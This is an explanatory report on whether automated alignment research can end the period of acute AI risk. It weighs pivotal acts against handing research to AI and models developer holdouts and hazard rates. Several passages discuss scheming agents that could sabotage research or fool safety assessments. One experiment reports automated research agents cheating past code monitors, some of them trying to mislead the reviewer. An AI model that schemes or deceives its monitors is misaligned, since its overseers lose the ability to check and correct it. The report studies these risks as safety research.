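# The gap between solving alignment and ending the period of acute AI risk

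## The period of acute risk and two plans for the first aligned AI

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, without seeking power or resisting correction. It matters most for superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, because people could not easily check what such a system was doing or take back control of it. OpenAI's announcement *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said that building superintelligence could lead to human extinction.

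Alignment research usually deals with one developer and one system. But several companies are building advanced AI, and an alignment method makes only the systems of the companies that use it safer. One company could build an aligned superintelligence, and a competitor could build an unaligned one months later. Anyone planning for such systems therefore has to decide what the first aligned ones should do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, argued that the first aligned systems must stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and then at its competitor Anthropic, wants them to take over alignment research.

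### What would end the acute risk period

The acute risk period is the time during which some developer could build an unaligned AI able to cause an irreversible catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. It can end if dangerous projects are stopped or made harmless, for example by defences that an unaligned system could not overcome. The protection has to last. If a government destroyed every chip factory in the world, AI development would stall, but a generation later other people would have rebuilt the factories, probably with better algorithms to run on the new chips, and the danger would return. People might use those years well, but the acute risk period would not have ended.

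The term was in use by 2017, when MIRI (2017) organised its strategy around it in a fundraising appeal. MIRI reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. Nobody yet knows in much detail what such a future looks like, and trying to settle the question in a hurry would probably lead to catastrophic mistakes. Humanity therefore needs a "stable period" in which to think, which cannot begin until the acute risk period ends. Ending it requires a suitable technology. MIRI thought the most likely source was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as smart as any person, which its developers would use for a small number of concrete science and engineering tasks. This reasoning led MIRI to a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the capabilities those tasks require, since every further capability would make the system harder to align.

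MIRI's plan left the work of aligning fully autonomous systems for the stable period, after the danger had passed, and MIRI expected developers to need only a limited part of that work beforehand. The developer would still need strong security, trustworthy command, and a long enough lead over its rivals to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all of its conditions.

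### The time limit and the pivotal act

The best-known argument that the first aligned AI must intervene in other people's projects comes from *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky would accept as aligned a powerful AGI that carried out the necessary task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, so his argument does not depend on requiring perfect safety.

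The argument starts from the spread of capability. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to do it too, followed by weaker and weaker actors, each with a smaller share of the world's computing power. In a conversation with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), he put the time during which very few actors have AGI at between three months and two years, and he called that the best case. He derives neither figure. The argument could still hold if both were well off, because it depends only on dangerous AI continuing to get cheaper to build. A longer window would, however, give the leaders more time to act before many others have AGI.

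Yudkowsky then considers the reply that the powerful actors could agree to hold back. He thinks this would only postpone the time limit, because hardware and software would keep improving and less powerful actors would eventually catch up. Restraint would remove the limit only if progress in both hardware and software came to a severe halt across the whole Earth.

On this argument, building an AI so weak that it is safe doesn't help either. He compares it to a sponge, which is also safe but doesn't prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later. The laboratory was his usual example of a large developer whose leaders openly disdained talk of AGI safety. So while only one or a few actors have AGI, they have to use it for something big enough to stop all the others. This is called a pivotal act, a single large action, usually carried out with an advanced AI, that ends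 the acute risk period by preventing others from building dangerous AI.

*AGI Ruin* also argues that an AI too weak to be dangerous could not perform a pivotal act. If it could, people could very likely perform the same act today without the AI. They plainly cannot, because they face rivals of about their own strength who do not want to be stopped. Yudkowsky's example of an act that is too weak is having a language model post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter to improve public debate. He thinks this would be good but would not stop anyone.

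Yudkowsky's example of a strong enough act has caused much confusion. In the 2021 conversation, the act was to "melt all GPUs" with self-replicating, molecule-sized machines released into the open air; in 2022 it became "burn all GPUs". He offered this as an illustration and wrote that he does not advocate it. The machines would have to navigate a very complex environment, which would make the AI behind them needlessly hard to align. The example serves as a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act takes. Every act he believes would work is far outside what is politically acceptable, so he chose one he could disown when people took offence. Ngo and Yudkowsky record that he had a different, more easily aligned act in mind but did not name it, so readers have an estimate of the power required but no proposal to assess.

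The argument from capability to catastrophe assumes that at least one of the actors who catch up will run an unaligned system, and that nobody else's aligned AI will be able to contain the damage. Yudkowsky accepts the first premise because he thinks alignment is so hard that latecomers have little chance of managing it. That reason is weaker if the leader already has a working method and can give it away, because one must then explain why the latecomers would not use it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputes the second premise and holds that aligned systems can reduce the risk without any single decisive act. Andrew Critch has a different objection, that an institution does harm merely by being willing to carry out a pivotal act. MIRI has since changed its strategy, and in 2023 it began to seek an international agreement among major governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human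 AI (MIRI, 2024).

Some writers use "pivotal act" more broadly. *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, defines such acts as those that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". It compares the situation to dealing from a deck until an ace turns up, where the aces are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for bad. A card that slows the dealing by 1% is not pivotal, but one that raises the share of aces that are red from 10% to 90% is, even though the dealing continues. A cure for cancer would not count, because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged.

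On the broad definition, a large enough acceleration of alignment research counts as a pivotal act, even if it doesn't prevent anyone from doing anything. In one of the Arbital examples, an AI designs a way to scan the brains of fifty human researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. The copies would still have to solve the alignment problem, and they might fail, but they could put decades or centuries of unhurried work into it while only weeks passed in the outside world.

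### Handing alignment research to AI

Ngo suggested something close to this in the 2021 conversation, when he proposed discussing, as a candidate pivotal act, an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would have to do the most dangerous kinds of work, writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail. He argued that anyone who could trust a system that far would do better to first carry out another pivotal act that needs a lower grade of alignment. Ngo thought that solving intellectual problems was less dangerous than pursuing outcomes in the world, and Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI has effects in the world. This part of their published exchange covers how dangerous the task is, but not whether faster alignment research, if it went well, would stop anyone from building an unaligned AI.

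Leike turned the idea into a research strategy in 2022, while he was at OpenAI. His goal was a "minimal viable product" for alignment, a term borrowed from business, where it means the simplest version of a product that does its job. For Leike, this was an AI aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AI. It would make possible automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most or all of that research.

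Leike argued that humans may be unable to find a complete solution to alignment unaided, so a direct attempt at the whole problem could fail however long it went on. Building an AI research assistant is a smaller goal. The assistant need not be smarter than the best human experts, because machines work faster than people and can try many things in parallel. People can also often judge ideas they could not have produced, so they could pick the best of a hundred or a million that an AI generated. The field had more promising projects than people to carry them out, and automation would let organisations make progress by using more computing power. Leike added that the system could be useful without access to the open internet and without telling its users everything it knew, so partial alignment might be enough. He acknowledged a serious drawback, which is that day-to-day alignment research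 looks much like any other machine learning research, so an AI that is good at alignment research may speed up other machine learning research even more. He expected machine learning research to become automated in any case.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) adopted Leike's name for the target and defined it more exactly as AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that this is a better goal than aligning a superintelligence directly. Such a researcher should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so humans who could build the superintelligence could build the researcher first and then continue with its help. In some scenarios, humans may be able to build an aligned superintelligence only with that help. This is a strong argument for tackling the technical problem in that order, but it does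 not cover what other developers do in the meantime.

Carlsmith distinguishes this goal from what he calls handoff, the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe and sound. An AI could do top-level alignment research for a long time while people still supervised it and stepped in when they saw a problem. He also warns that capability restraint, deliberate limits on how fast AI systems become more powerful, "remains extremely important". Automated researchers still need time and computing power, and a developer in a race may give them too little of both.

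OpenAI adopted the strategy on a large scale in July 2023. It put Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in charge of a new Superalignment team to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The company would then run this researcher on vast amounts of computing power to align successive generations of AI, up to superintelligence. To make the first automated researcher trustworthy, the team planned to use AI to help judge work too difficult for people to judge alone, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to check whether its tests caught them. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

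OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, after both leaders resigned. Half a dozen sources told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything near the promised share. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Both OpenAI and Anthropic still pursue the team's aim. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that would advance both deep learning and alignment under human supervision, but concedes that the company does not yet know how to get safely all the way to AI that improves itself. Anthropic has begun experiments with automated alignment researchers, and Leike, who works there, restated his goal in *Alignment is not solved* as a model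 that is as good at alignment research as his own team and that the team trusts more than itself.

### A state of the world and a body of knowledge

Yudkowsky and Leike would judge success differently. For Yudkowsky, a pivotal act succeeds if no developer can afterward build an AI that causes an irreversible catastrophe, even if the method behind the AI that performed the act was crude, secret and fit for only a single task.

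For its Superalignment programme, OpenAI said in a footnote that a solution to the alignment problem would include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community that the problem has been solved. That community could be rightly convinced while a developer that had ignored its findings finished training an unaligned superintelligence. OpenAI's announcement did list new governance institutions as a separate need, and the company planned to share its results broadly and help make other companies' models safe. It did not explain what would happen if another company declined the help.

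The two plans also differ in when they fully solve alignment. MIRI wanted to end the danger with a small amount of alignment and a great deal of power, then finish the research in safety. Leike's strategy puts the research first and requires no power over anyone else, which makes it far easier for a company to announce and for a government to tolerate. If everything went well, at least one developer would know how to build an aligned superintelligence. The acute risk period would continue for as long as some other developer could build an unaligned one and nothing reliably prevented it.

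## What successful alignment research would produce and whose systems it would cover

If one developer succeeds at alignment research, how much that protects anyone else depends on what the research produces. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe an automated research programme in enough detail to show what it would produce. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and their model draws on several published plans, including Leike's.

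### Agent N and its successor

In this model, AI development is a numbered sequence of agents, each more capable than the last. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on techniques for aligning Agent N+1. They finish with an overall safety assessment, in which they use all the evidence to estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective. The estimate has to be calibrated, so that among many agents given a 99% probability of not scheming, about 99% are in fact not scheming. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the work on aligning Agent N+2, and so on. Agent 0 must not be scheming, or the chain cannot start safely. The hope is that each agent will be able to align the next if the next is only slightly more capable.

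Humans do less of the work as the sequence goes on. At first they choose the research directions and assemble the assessment, while the agents run experiments, build test environments and watch other models for misbehaviour. Later the agents invent new lines of research and new measures of success, and write more of the assessment. The humans then judge the results much as a funding body judges research it has funded.

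Each round produces a deployed agent, an assessment of that agent, and a body of research on how to align it. The assessment covers one model from one training run, so a competitor with a different model would have to gather its own evidence. Only the research could make another developer's systems safer, and nothing in this model of the programme requires the first developer to release it. The research might also be hard to pass on late in the programme. Bowkis and colleagues expect the assessments to increasingly use concepts and structures unfamiliar to humans, and a company that received one might be unable to check it without AI researchers about as good as the ones that wrote it.

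### Four possible products

At minimum, a successful programme would produce one aligned system. That would not make any other developer's system safer, though a competitor might buy access to the aligned system and stop training its own. If the developer published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone could run the system or retrain it, including in ways that undid the alignment.

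The developer might have a method that works on each new model it builds but fails on other developers' models, because the method depends on something peculiar to its own data, model design or software. Publishing the method would then do little good by itself. A competitor would need the original training pipeline or base model, or would have to repeat enough of the research to adapt the method to its own models. Developers with too few researchers or too little computing power would find that research hardest to repeat.

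A general method could make any developer's systems safer if the developer used it. Someone would first have to publish or license it. The developer would then need enough computing power for the extra training and testing, people or AI agents able to implement the method, and control over the training of its own model. A firm that builds products on another company's model, with access only over the internet, would mostly depend on that company to apply the method. Developers would also have to want to use it. *Planning for extreme AI risks*, which advises a hypothetical developer called Magma, lists lowering other developers' costs of mitigating dangerous AI as one goal and increasing their motivation to do so as another.

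Even if a general method existed, competitors and governments could only guess which developers had used it unless outsiders could check. A method that outsiders can check doesn't directly protect more systems than another general method would, but it lets people find out which developers' systems are still dangerous. Checking requires the developer to open its training code, data and records to an inspector, who has to confirm that the training they describe produced the model in use.

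### How well methods have transferred so far

Two experiments at Anthropic give some early evidence on whether automated researchers find methods that work generally or only in a particular setting. In the earlier one, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked Claude agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. This stands in for the problem of humans supervising AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

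The agents had found their methods on two small open models from Alibaba, using data on which of two chat replies people prefer. Wen and colleagues then tried two of the methods on other data. Both worked on mathematics problems, but only one worked on coding. The other failed there because it relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much worse for code. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training system, where it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they failed to get good enough initial judgments from Sonnet, and that a better technique might have worked. Still, they conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with. One failed attempt is weak evidence, but another developer would have to make the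 same kind of move, from the models in a publication to a large model of its own.

The later experiment, from August 2026, gave more encouraging results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic Fellows Program project, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten failures that public benchmarks already measure. These included deception, hallucination, complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour on one GPU, checked the score and tried again. The small models came from Alibaba, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI, so Claude was always aligning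 a model that another organisation had built.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. If a model scores 0.4 before training and 0.7 afterwards, and 1 is perfect, the method has closed half the gap. For each failure, they combined three to five benchmarks so that a method had to improve all of them to score above zero. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over when the experimenters ran the selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

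Part of the explanation may be that the agents had to submit each method as a complete program for training a model, and were forbidden from copying the behaviour of a stronger one. About three quarters of the methods used the small model's own answers as training material, and a different model could generate its own. The breadth of the tests also mattered. When Chen and colleagues scored agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2% on a second prompt injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third.

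Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest. The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from their results and the humans could not, and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The cost may matter more in determining who could use such methods. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour, and agents that started from a human's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. A developer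 with few alignment specialists could therefore do this kind of work with access to a good enough AI. Anthropic has released the software so that others can use it on their own models.

Adopting one of these methods might reduce a model's performance. The experimenters rejected any method that clearly damaged mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following, but they could have missed any drop smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods made the models somewhat worse at following detailed instructions, and for five of the failed methods the measured drop was 9.5 to 12 points.

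The experiment did not test whether another developer would adopt a method and fit it into its own production training. Anthropic's team ran the training itself, on models whose weights anyone can download. The team also did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a company might well do afterwards. The models were far from superhuman, and tests already existed for the failures, whereas a superhuman system that hid its objectives from its examiners would pose a different problem.

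### Which work each developer would have to repeat

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes three activities that discussions of automation often treat as one. Empirical research involves designing and running experiments, for instance to find out which training methods raise a score. Conceptual research is meant to improve people's understanding of what alignment should aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it. Direct work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or supervising it during training. Cotton-Barratt compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering.

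The distinction is meant for planning automation, but it also helps separate what developers can share from what each must do for itself. Conceptual results should be the easiest to share. A good definition of honesty, or a sound way of testing for it, is not specific to any one model, and the August experiment depended on benchmarks that many groups had published. Empirical findings can be shared as papers and code, though the Sonnet 4 attempt suggests that a recipient will need to test them again on its own models. Direct work applies only to the system it was done on, so a competitor gains nothing from knowing that Anthropic has carefully audited its own training data.

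Chen and colleagues came closest to a step from Agent N to Agent N+1 when they had Claude Sonnet 5 work directly on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This version had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could write training data but could not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best, which used about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. No outside group could have done this, because only Anthropic can train Opus. The team also ran new searches on two open models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each search used twelve agents with eight GPUs apiece for a week, or about 16,000 GPU-hours per model. A large AI company can afford that, but each developer would have to pay for it again for its own models.

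The same developer may also have to repeat the work for its next model, because the old techniques might no longer work. Cotton-Barratt thinks that direct work could in principle make a system entirely safe, but doubts that anyone could be very confident of this without better conceptual research. Good automated conceptual research would come close to solving the whole problem, because it could lay the groundwork for automating the other two kinds. Cotton-Barratt expects empirical research to be easier to automate, since it needs much the same abilities as research on making AI more capable and produces clearer signs of progress. Developers might therefore have plenty of training recipes to share before they have good ways of telling whether they work.

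Cotton-Barratt suggests that developers could become better at building aligned systems than at measuring their alignment. Outsiders would then find it hard to check a competitor's system, because testing the finished model would not be enough and they would have to examine how the company had trained it. Chen and colleagues monitored the development process in a similar way in their own experiment. One AI monitor read the code of every proposed method, and another compared the code with the agent's written description. Any change to the code required fresh approval, and the scoring system refused methods that lacked it. Even so, a later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in eight of those the agent had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. The experimenters controlled the computers, the code and the test data, which an inspector visiting a competitor would not.

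### When the assessment is convincing but wrong

Bowkis and colleagues describe three ways their programme could fail. A scheming agent could sabotage the research. The researchers could fail to find a way to align the next agent, in which case they would at least know that they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues worry most that honest work could produce a persuasive safety assessment with serious errors, leading the developer to deploy a misaligned system while confident that it is safe.

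They trace this danger to the limits of the available evidence. Nobody can safely put a powerful AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and see whether it does, so researchers rely on indirect tests and have to judge how much those tests reveal. For now, they can reliably test methods only on models weaker than humans. AI systems that do research and are trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that humans do not notice, and agents that share weights and training data may all make the same ones.

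Evidence from several studies is also hard to combine, because the studies may share a false assumption. Suppose ten studies each have an even chance of missing a scheming agent. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. But if all ten rest on the same assumption, and there is a 10% chance that it is false and makes every study fail, the chance that all ten miss the agent is at least one in ten. An assessment that treated the studies as independent would then be far too confident, even if each study was sound on its own terms. If many developers adopted a general method that rested on such an assumption, a false assumption would lead them all to make the same error.

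Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing failures that fixed benchmarks could score, and they acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is harder to judge. No one yet knows whether AI can do that harder research safely. From here on, this report assumes that it can, and that at least one developer has correctly assessed its own system and has a method that works on superhuman AI.

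## The argument that automating alignment research only postpones coordination

Critics of automated alignment research say that even a developer with a working alignment method would still face the problem it put off at the start, which is that other developers can build an unaligned system without its permission. The deferral claim is their claim that automating alignment research postpones this coordination problem and does not solve it. It has three premises and a conclusion:

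1. An alignment method binds nobody. A developer that knows about it can still decline to use it.
2. Several developers will become able to build dangerous AI at about the same time.
3. A single holdout, meaning a developer that is able to build dangerous AI and does not use a known alignment method, can be enough to cause an irreversible catastrophe.
4. The acute risk period therefore continues until every such developer has adopted a method or somebody has stopped it.

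On this argument, the coordination problem will remain when the research is finished, and there may be less time left to deal with it.

### How well the premises hold

Knowing a method does not oblige anyone to use it. Biologists know how to build laboratories that can safely contain the most dangerous viruses, but other biologists can still study those viruses in less secure ones. Someone still had to invent better containment, and making sure that laboratories use it is a separate job for other people.

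How many developers decline an alignment method will depend partly on the alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. It will also depend on how far the method can be trusted. A developer may have evidence that a method works up to a certain level of capability and no evidence beyond that. A competitor could adopt the method in good faith, then train a model beyond that level to win customers. It would then run the same risk as a developer that had declined the method, without having decided to. Developers may therefore have to adopt new methods with each generation of AI.

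Some evidence suggests that several developers will reach dangerous capability close together. According to Piper's *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to hand as much of their research and development as possible to AI over the next two years. In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander discusses what a careful company could do with its lead, using two months and six months as examples.

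A company that leads by only a few months could still have much better technology. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, writes that the six months after AI research becomes fully automated could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. A six-month lead might then equal a decade of progress at the recent pace. This would matter a great deal in a contest between the leader and a competitor. But the argument's premise is about when competitors become able to build something dangerous, and they can reach that point however far ahead the leader is, unless the leader uses its advantage to prevent them.

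The premise that one holdout can be enough is more open to dispute. Christiano accepted part of it in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*. He wrote that if someone had incredibly powerful unaligned AI systems running on a server farm, humanity would be very unlikely to keep meaningful control over its future. But he disagreed with Yudkowsky about what the rest of the world would look like by then. He expected AI to improve gradually, so that before any system could overpower humanity with molecular machines, earlier systems would have either killed people in more boring ways or radically advanced human research and development. In the second case, a holdout's AI would face people with very advanced technology and AI of their own. Whether it could still cause an irreversible catastrophe would depend on the offence-defence balance, meaning the resources needed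 to protect against an attack compared with those needed to carry it out.

The conclusion also overlooks defences. If aligned AI could reliably contain whatever a holdout built, the danger would be over even though the holdout had neither adopted an alignment method nor stopped work. A more careful conclusion would be that every developer must adopt a method, stop, or become unable to do irreversible harm. The critics would still be right that a method does not bring any of this about by itself. But defences do not require developers to agree, so "coordination" describes only part of the remaining work.

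### Doubts about the research and fears of misuse

People who doubt that AI can do alignment research often also argue that automating it only postpones coordination, but the two claims are independent. Bowkis and colleagues worry that automated research could produce a convincing safety assessment that is wrong. According to Reed's summary, one of those colleagues, Geoffrey Irving, later told the 80,000 Hours Podcast that companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is a lack of compelling evidence that they will survive the transition beyond human-level AI. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström describes the closest thing OpenAI and Anthropic have to a plan as a hope that increasingly capable AI will discover how to align itself.

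If these doubts are justified, the danger comes from the leading developer's own system. The deferral claim assumes that this system is safe, and it could be true even if all the doubts were unfounded. Someone could also share the doubts but reject the deferral claim, for example because they thought a method would spread quickly if anyone found one.

Alignment also doesn't prevent misuse, because an aligned AI does what its developers intend, and developers can intend harm. A general could use an aligned system to seize power, and a terrorist could use one to design a disease. These dangers would remain even if every developer adopted the alignment method.

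The distinction matters in practice because the remedies can conflict. Giving the method to everyone as cheaply as possible should reduce the number of holdouts. But a method that makes AI follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to people who give it harmful instructions, and could speed up the sale of more capable systems. A developer deciding whether to publish the method would have to weigh these risks against the danger from holdouts.

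### Versions of the claim

Some people at the leading companies accept the conclusion. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) paraphrases Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that OpenAI will hold back further scaling by itself if necessary but cannot manage the risk alone, and that enforcing formal safety standards will take international coordination. Christiano wrote in the same month, September 2026, that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require domestic and international coordination "to ensure global consistency". Neither treats this as a reason to give up on alignment research, and Pachocki considers alignment the core problem of AI research.

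Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, makes a harsher criticism in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026). He thinks most AI companies know that letting AI take charge of the world would be deeply unpopular and a poor solution, but have nothing better. They talk vaguely about doing something democratic and hope people will work out the rest later with the help of wiser AIs. Every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. His complaint is more about who would govern a world with superintelligence than about holdouts, but he too objects to companies putting off a political question until they have an AI that might answer it.

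Critics also apply the argument to an earlier step, the research itself. Several organisations will probably learn to automate research at about the same time, and each will have to divide its automated researchers between alignment and making AI more capable. If most of these researchers work on capabilities, the world could learn how to build dangerous AI before it learns how to align it. On this view, the developers that hold most of the automated research capacity have to prioritise alignment, so one responsible company is not enough. If three companies held 40%, 35% and 25% of the capacity, any two of them could meet this condition together, but none could meet it alone.

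A majority of companies is easier to get than unanimity, because one small holdout can't decide the outcome. But the companies in the majority would put themselves at a disadvantage, because progress in capabilities speeds up later research, including capabilities research, more than progress in alignment speeds up later alignment research. Companies already assign most of their human researchers to capabilities and only a small share to alignment, and a company with a competitor a few months behind would have the same reasons to divide its AI researchers that way.

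One reply is that the share of resources spent on alignment may not have to grow. A company that always spent 5% would get more alignment work out of it as its AI researchers improved, and this might keep up with the growing difficulty of the problem, though nobody knows whether it would. Even if most companies prioritised alignment, that would only make it more likely that a method exists in time, and a company outside the majority could still decline to use it.

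### Whether postponing the problem makes it easier

Postponing coordination can make sense if it will be easier later. Before anyone has solved alignment, a worried developer has to ask its competitors to stop building more capable AI. Afterwards it can ask them to keep going but use a particular method, which is a much smaller sacrifice. It would also have better AI to help with the negotiation. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* presents automated alignment research as one part of "AI for AI safety", a larger project of using AI labour to improve civilisation's ability to handle the alignment problem. Some of that labour could go into verifying agreements or designing institutions.

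The main problem with waiting is that it leaves little time to coordinate. Governments can take years to negotiate a treaty and set up a body to enforce it, and a developer with a few months' lead would have to do it all in those months. Other governments and companies might also distrust a plan from one company's AI, even if the plan was good. For reasons like these, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favours a deal between the United States and China to slow development first, which he describes in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

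Alexander defends postponement as a fallback. He groups the AI Futures Project's plans into two broad kinds. In Plan A, people work for a global pause that would ideally last for decades. Plan C applies if nobody manages to get one. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless company lasted. They would spend those months using AI on the brink of superintelligence to research alignment. Just before the careless company caught up, they would release a superintelligence they hoped was aligned. Alexander calls this dangerous, but finds it hard to think of anything better if a global pause does not come in time.

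Plan C already includes some coordination, since the leading companies have to pause together, but it leaves the hardest part until last. The companies release their system because a careless competitor is about to finish its own, so at least one likely holdout remains at the moment of release. The aligned superintelligence would have to persuade, contain or stop that competitor very soon afterwards.

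### The chance that every developer adopts the method

Critics worry about holdouts even if nearly everyone is responsible, because the chance of at least one holdout grows with the number of developers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten developers can build dangerous AI, and that each independently adopts the method with probability 0.95. The chance that all ten adopt it is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. With twenty developers, it is about 0.36. For a 95% chance that all ten adopt it, each would need to be about 99.5% likely to do so.

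These figures are chances of universal adoption, which are lower than the chances of avoiding catastrophe because a holdout might align its system by luck, or others might contain it. If each holdout had an even chance of causing a catastrophe, each developer would have a 0.975 chance of not causing one, and the chance that none of the ten did would be 0.975 to the tenth power, or about 0.78. But developers may have to adopt new methods more than once. If the ten developers had to decide separately for each of three generations of AI, with the same odds each time, the chance of universal adoption throughout would be about 0.21.

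This result depends heavily on the assumption that developers decide independently, which is probably false. Suppose that governments have a 90% chance of passing and enforcing a law that makes every developer use the method, and that if they fail, each developer adopts it with probability 0.5. Each developer's overall chance of adopting is still 0.95, since 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. But the chance that all ten adopt rises from 0.60 to 0.90, and it is also 0.90 for twenty developers. The number of developers hardly matters because the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the law is passed and enforced. The risk is also more concentrated, since about half of the developers are holdouts in the 10% of cases where the law fails.

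Shared suppliers could have a similar effect. If most developers rented computing power from the same few companies, those companies could require the method in their contracts. Developers that built on another company's model might get the method without choosing it. A few suppliers would then decide for most developers, so the outcome would depend on whether those suppliers decided well.

Decisions can also be linked in the opposite way. If an alignment method slows its users down, a developer may gain more from holding out when all of its competitors have adopted it. In the extreme case, there is never more than one holdout. If each of ten developers had a 5% chance of being that holdout, the chance of universal adoption would be only 50%, and with twenty developers there would always be a holdout. Anyone who argues from the figure of 0.60 therefore first has to ask what would make developers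 choose alike. A method that takes little time or money to use, or that some authority requires, could make universal adoption likely even among many developers.

### How the danger adds up over time

Adoption is only one way to reduce the danger, and the danger changes from year to year. The hazard rate is the chance per year of an irreversible catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard rate over a period adds up to H, the chance of getting through that period without a catastrophe is exp(−H). At a constant hazard rate of 10% a year, H is 2 over twenty years, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 14%. At a constant 5%, H is 1 and the chance rises to about 37%, so a catastrophe within twenty years is still more likely than not if the hazard rate is halved once and then stays there.

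The result is very different if the hazard rate keeps falling. Suppose that it starts at 10% and declines smoothly, halving every year. The total over twenty years is then 0.1 divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.144, which gives a chance of survival of about 87%. (If the rate dropped in yearly steps, with a full first year at 10%, the chance would be about 82%.) These are again illustrations:

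| How the hazard rate changes | Chance of surviving 20 years | Chance of surviving 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 14% | under 0.01% |
| Stays at 5% | 37% | 0.7% |
| Starts at 10%, halves every five years | 51% | 49% |
| Starts at 10%, halves every year until it reaches 1%, then stays there | 74% | 33% |
| Starts at 10%, halves every year | 87% | 87% |

In the last row, no single action ends the danger. People make the world somewhat safer each year, and this is enough because the risk shrinks so fast that all the later years together add very little.

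### Christiano's reply of 2022

Christiano's objection to pivotal acts is easiest to understand in terms of hazard rates, though he did not put it that way. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he called the idea of a pivotal act misguided, because "no particular act needs to be pivotal in order to greatly reduce the risk". He thought looking for one leads to unrealistic pictures of the future and of what AI companies should do.

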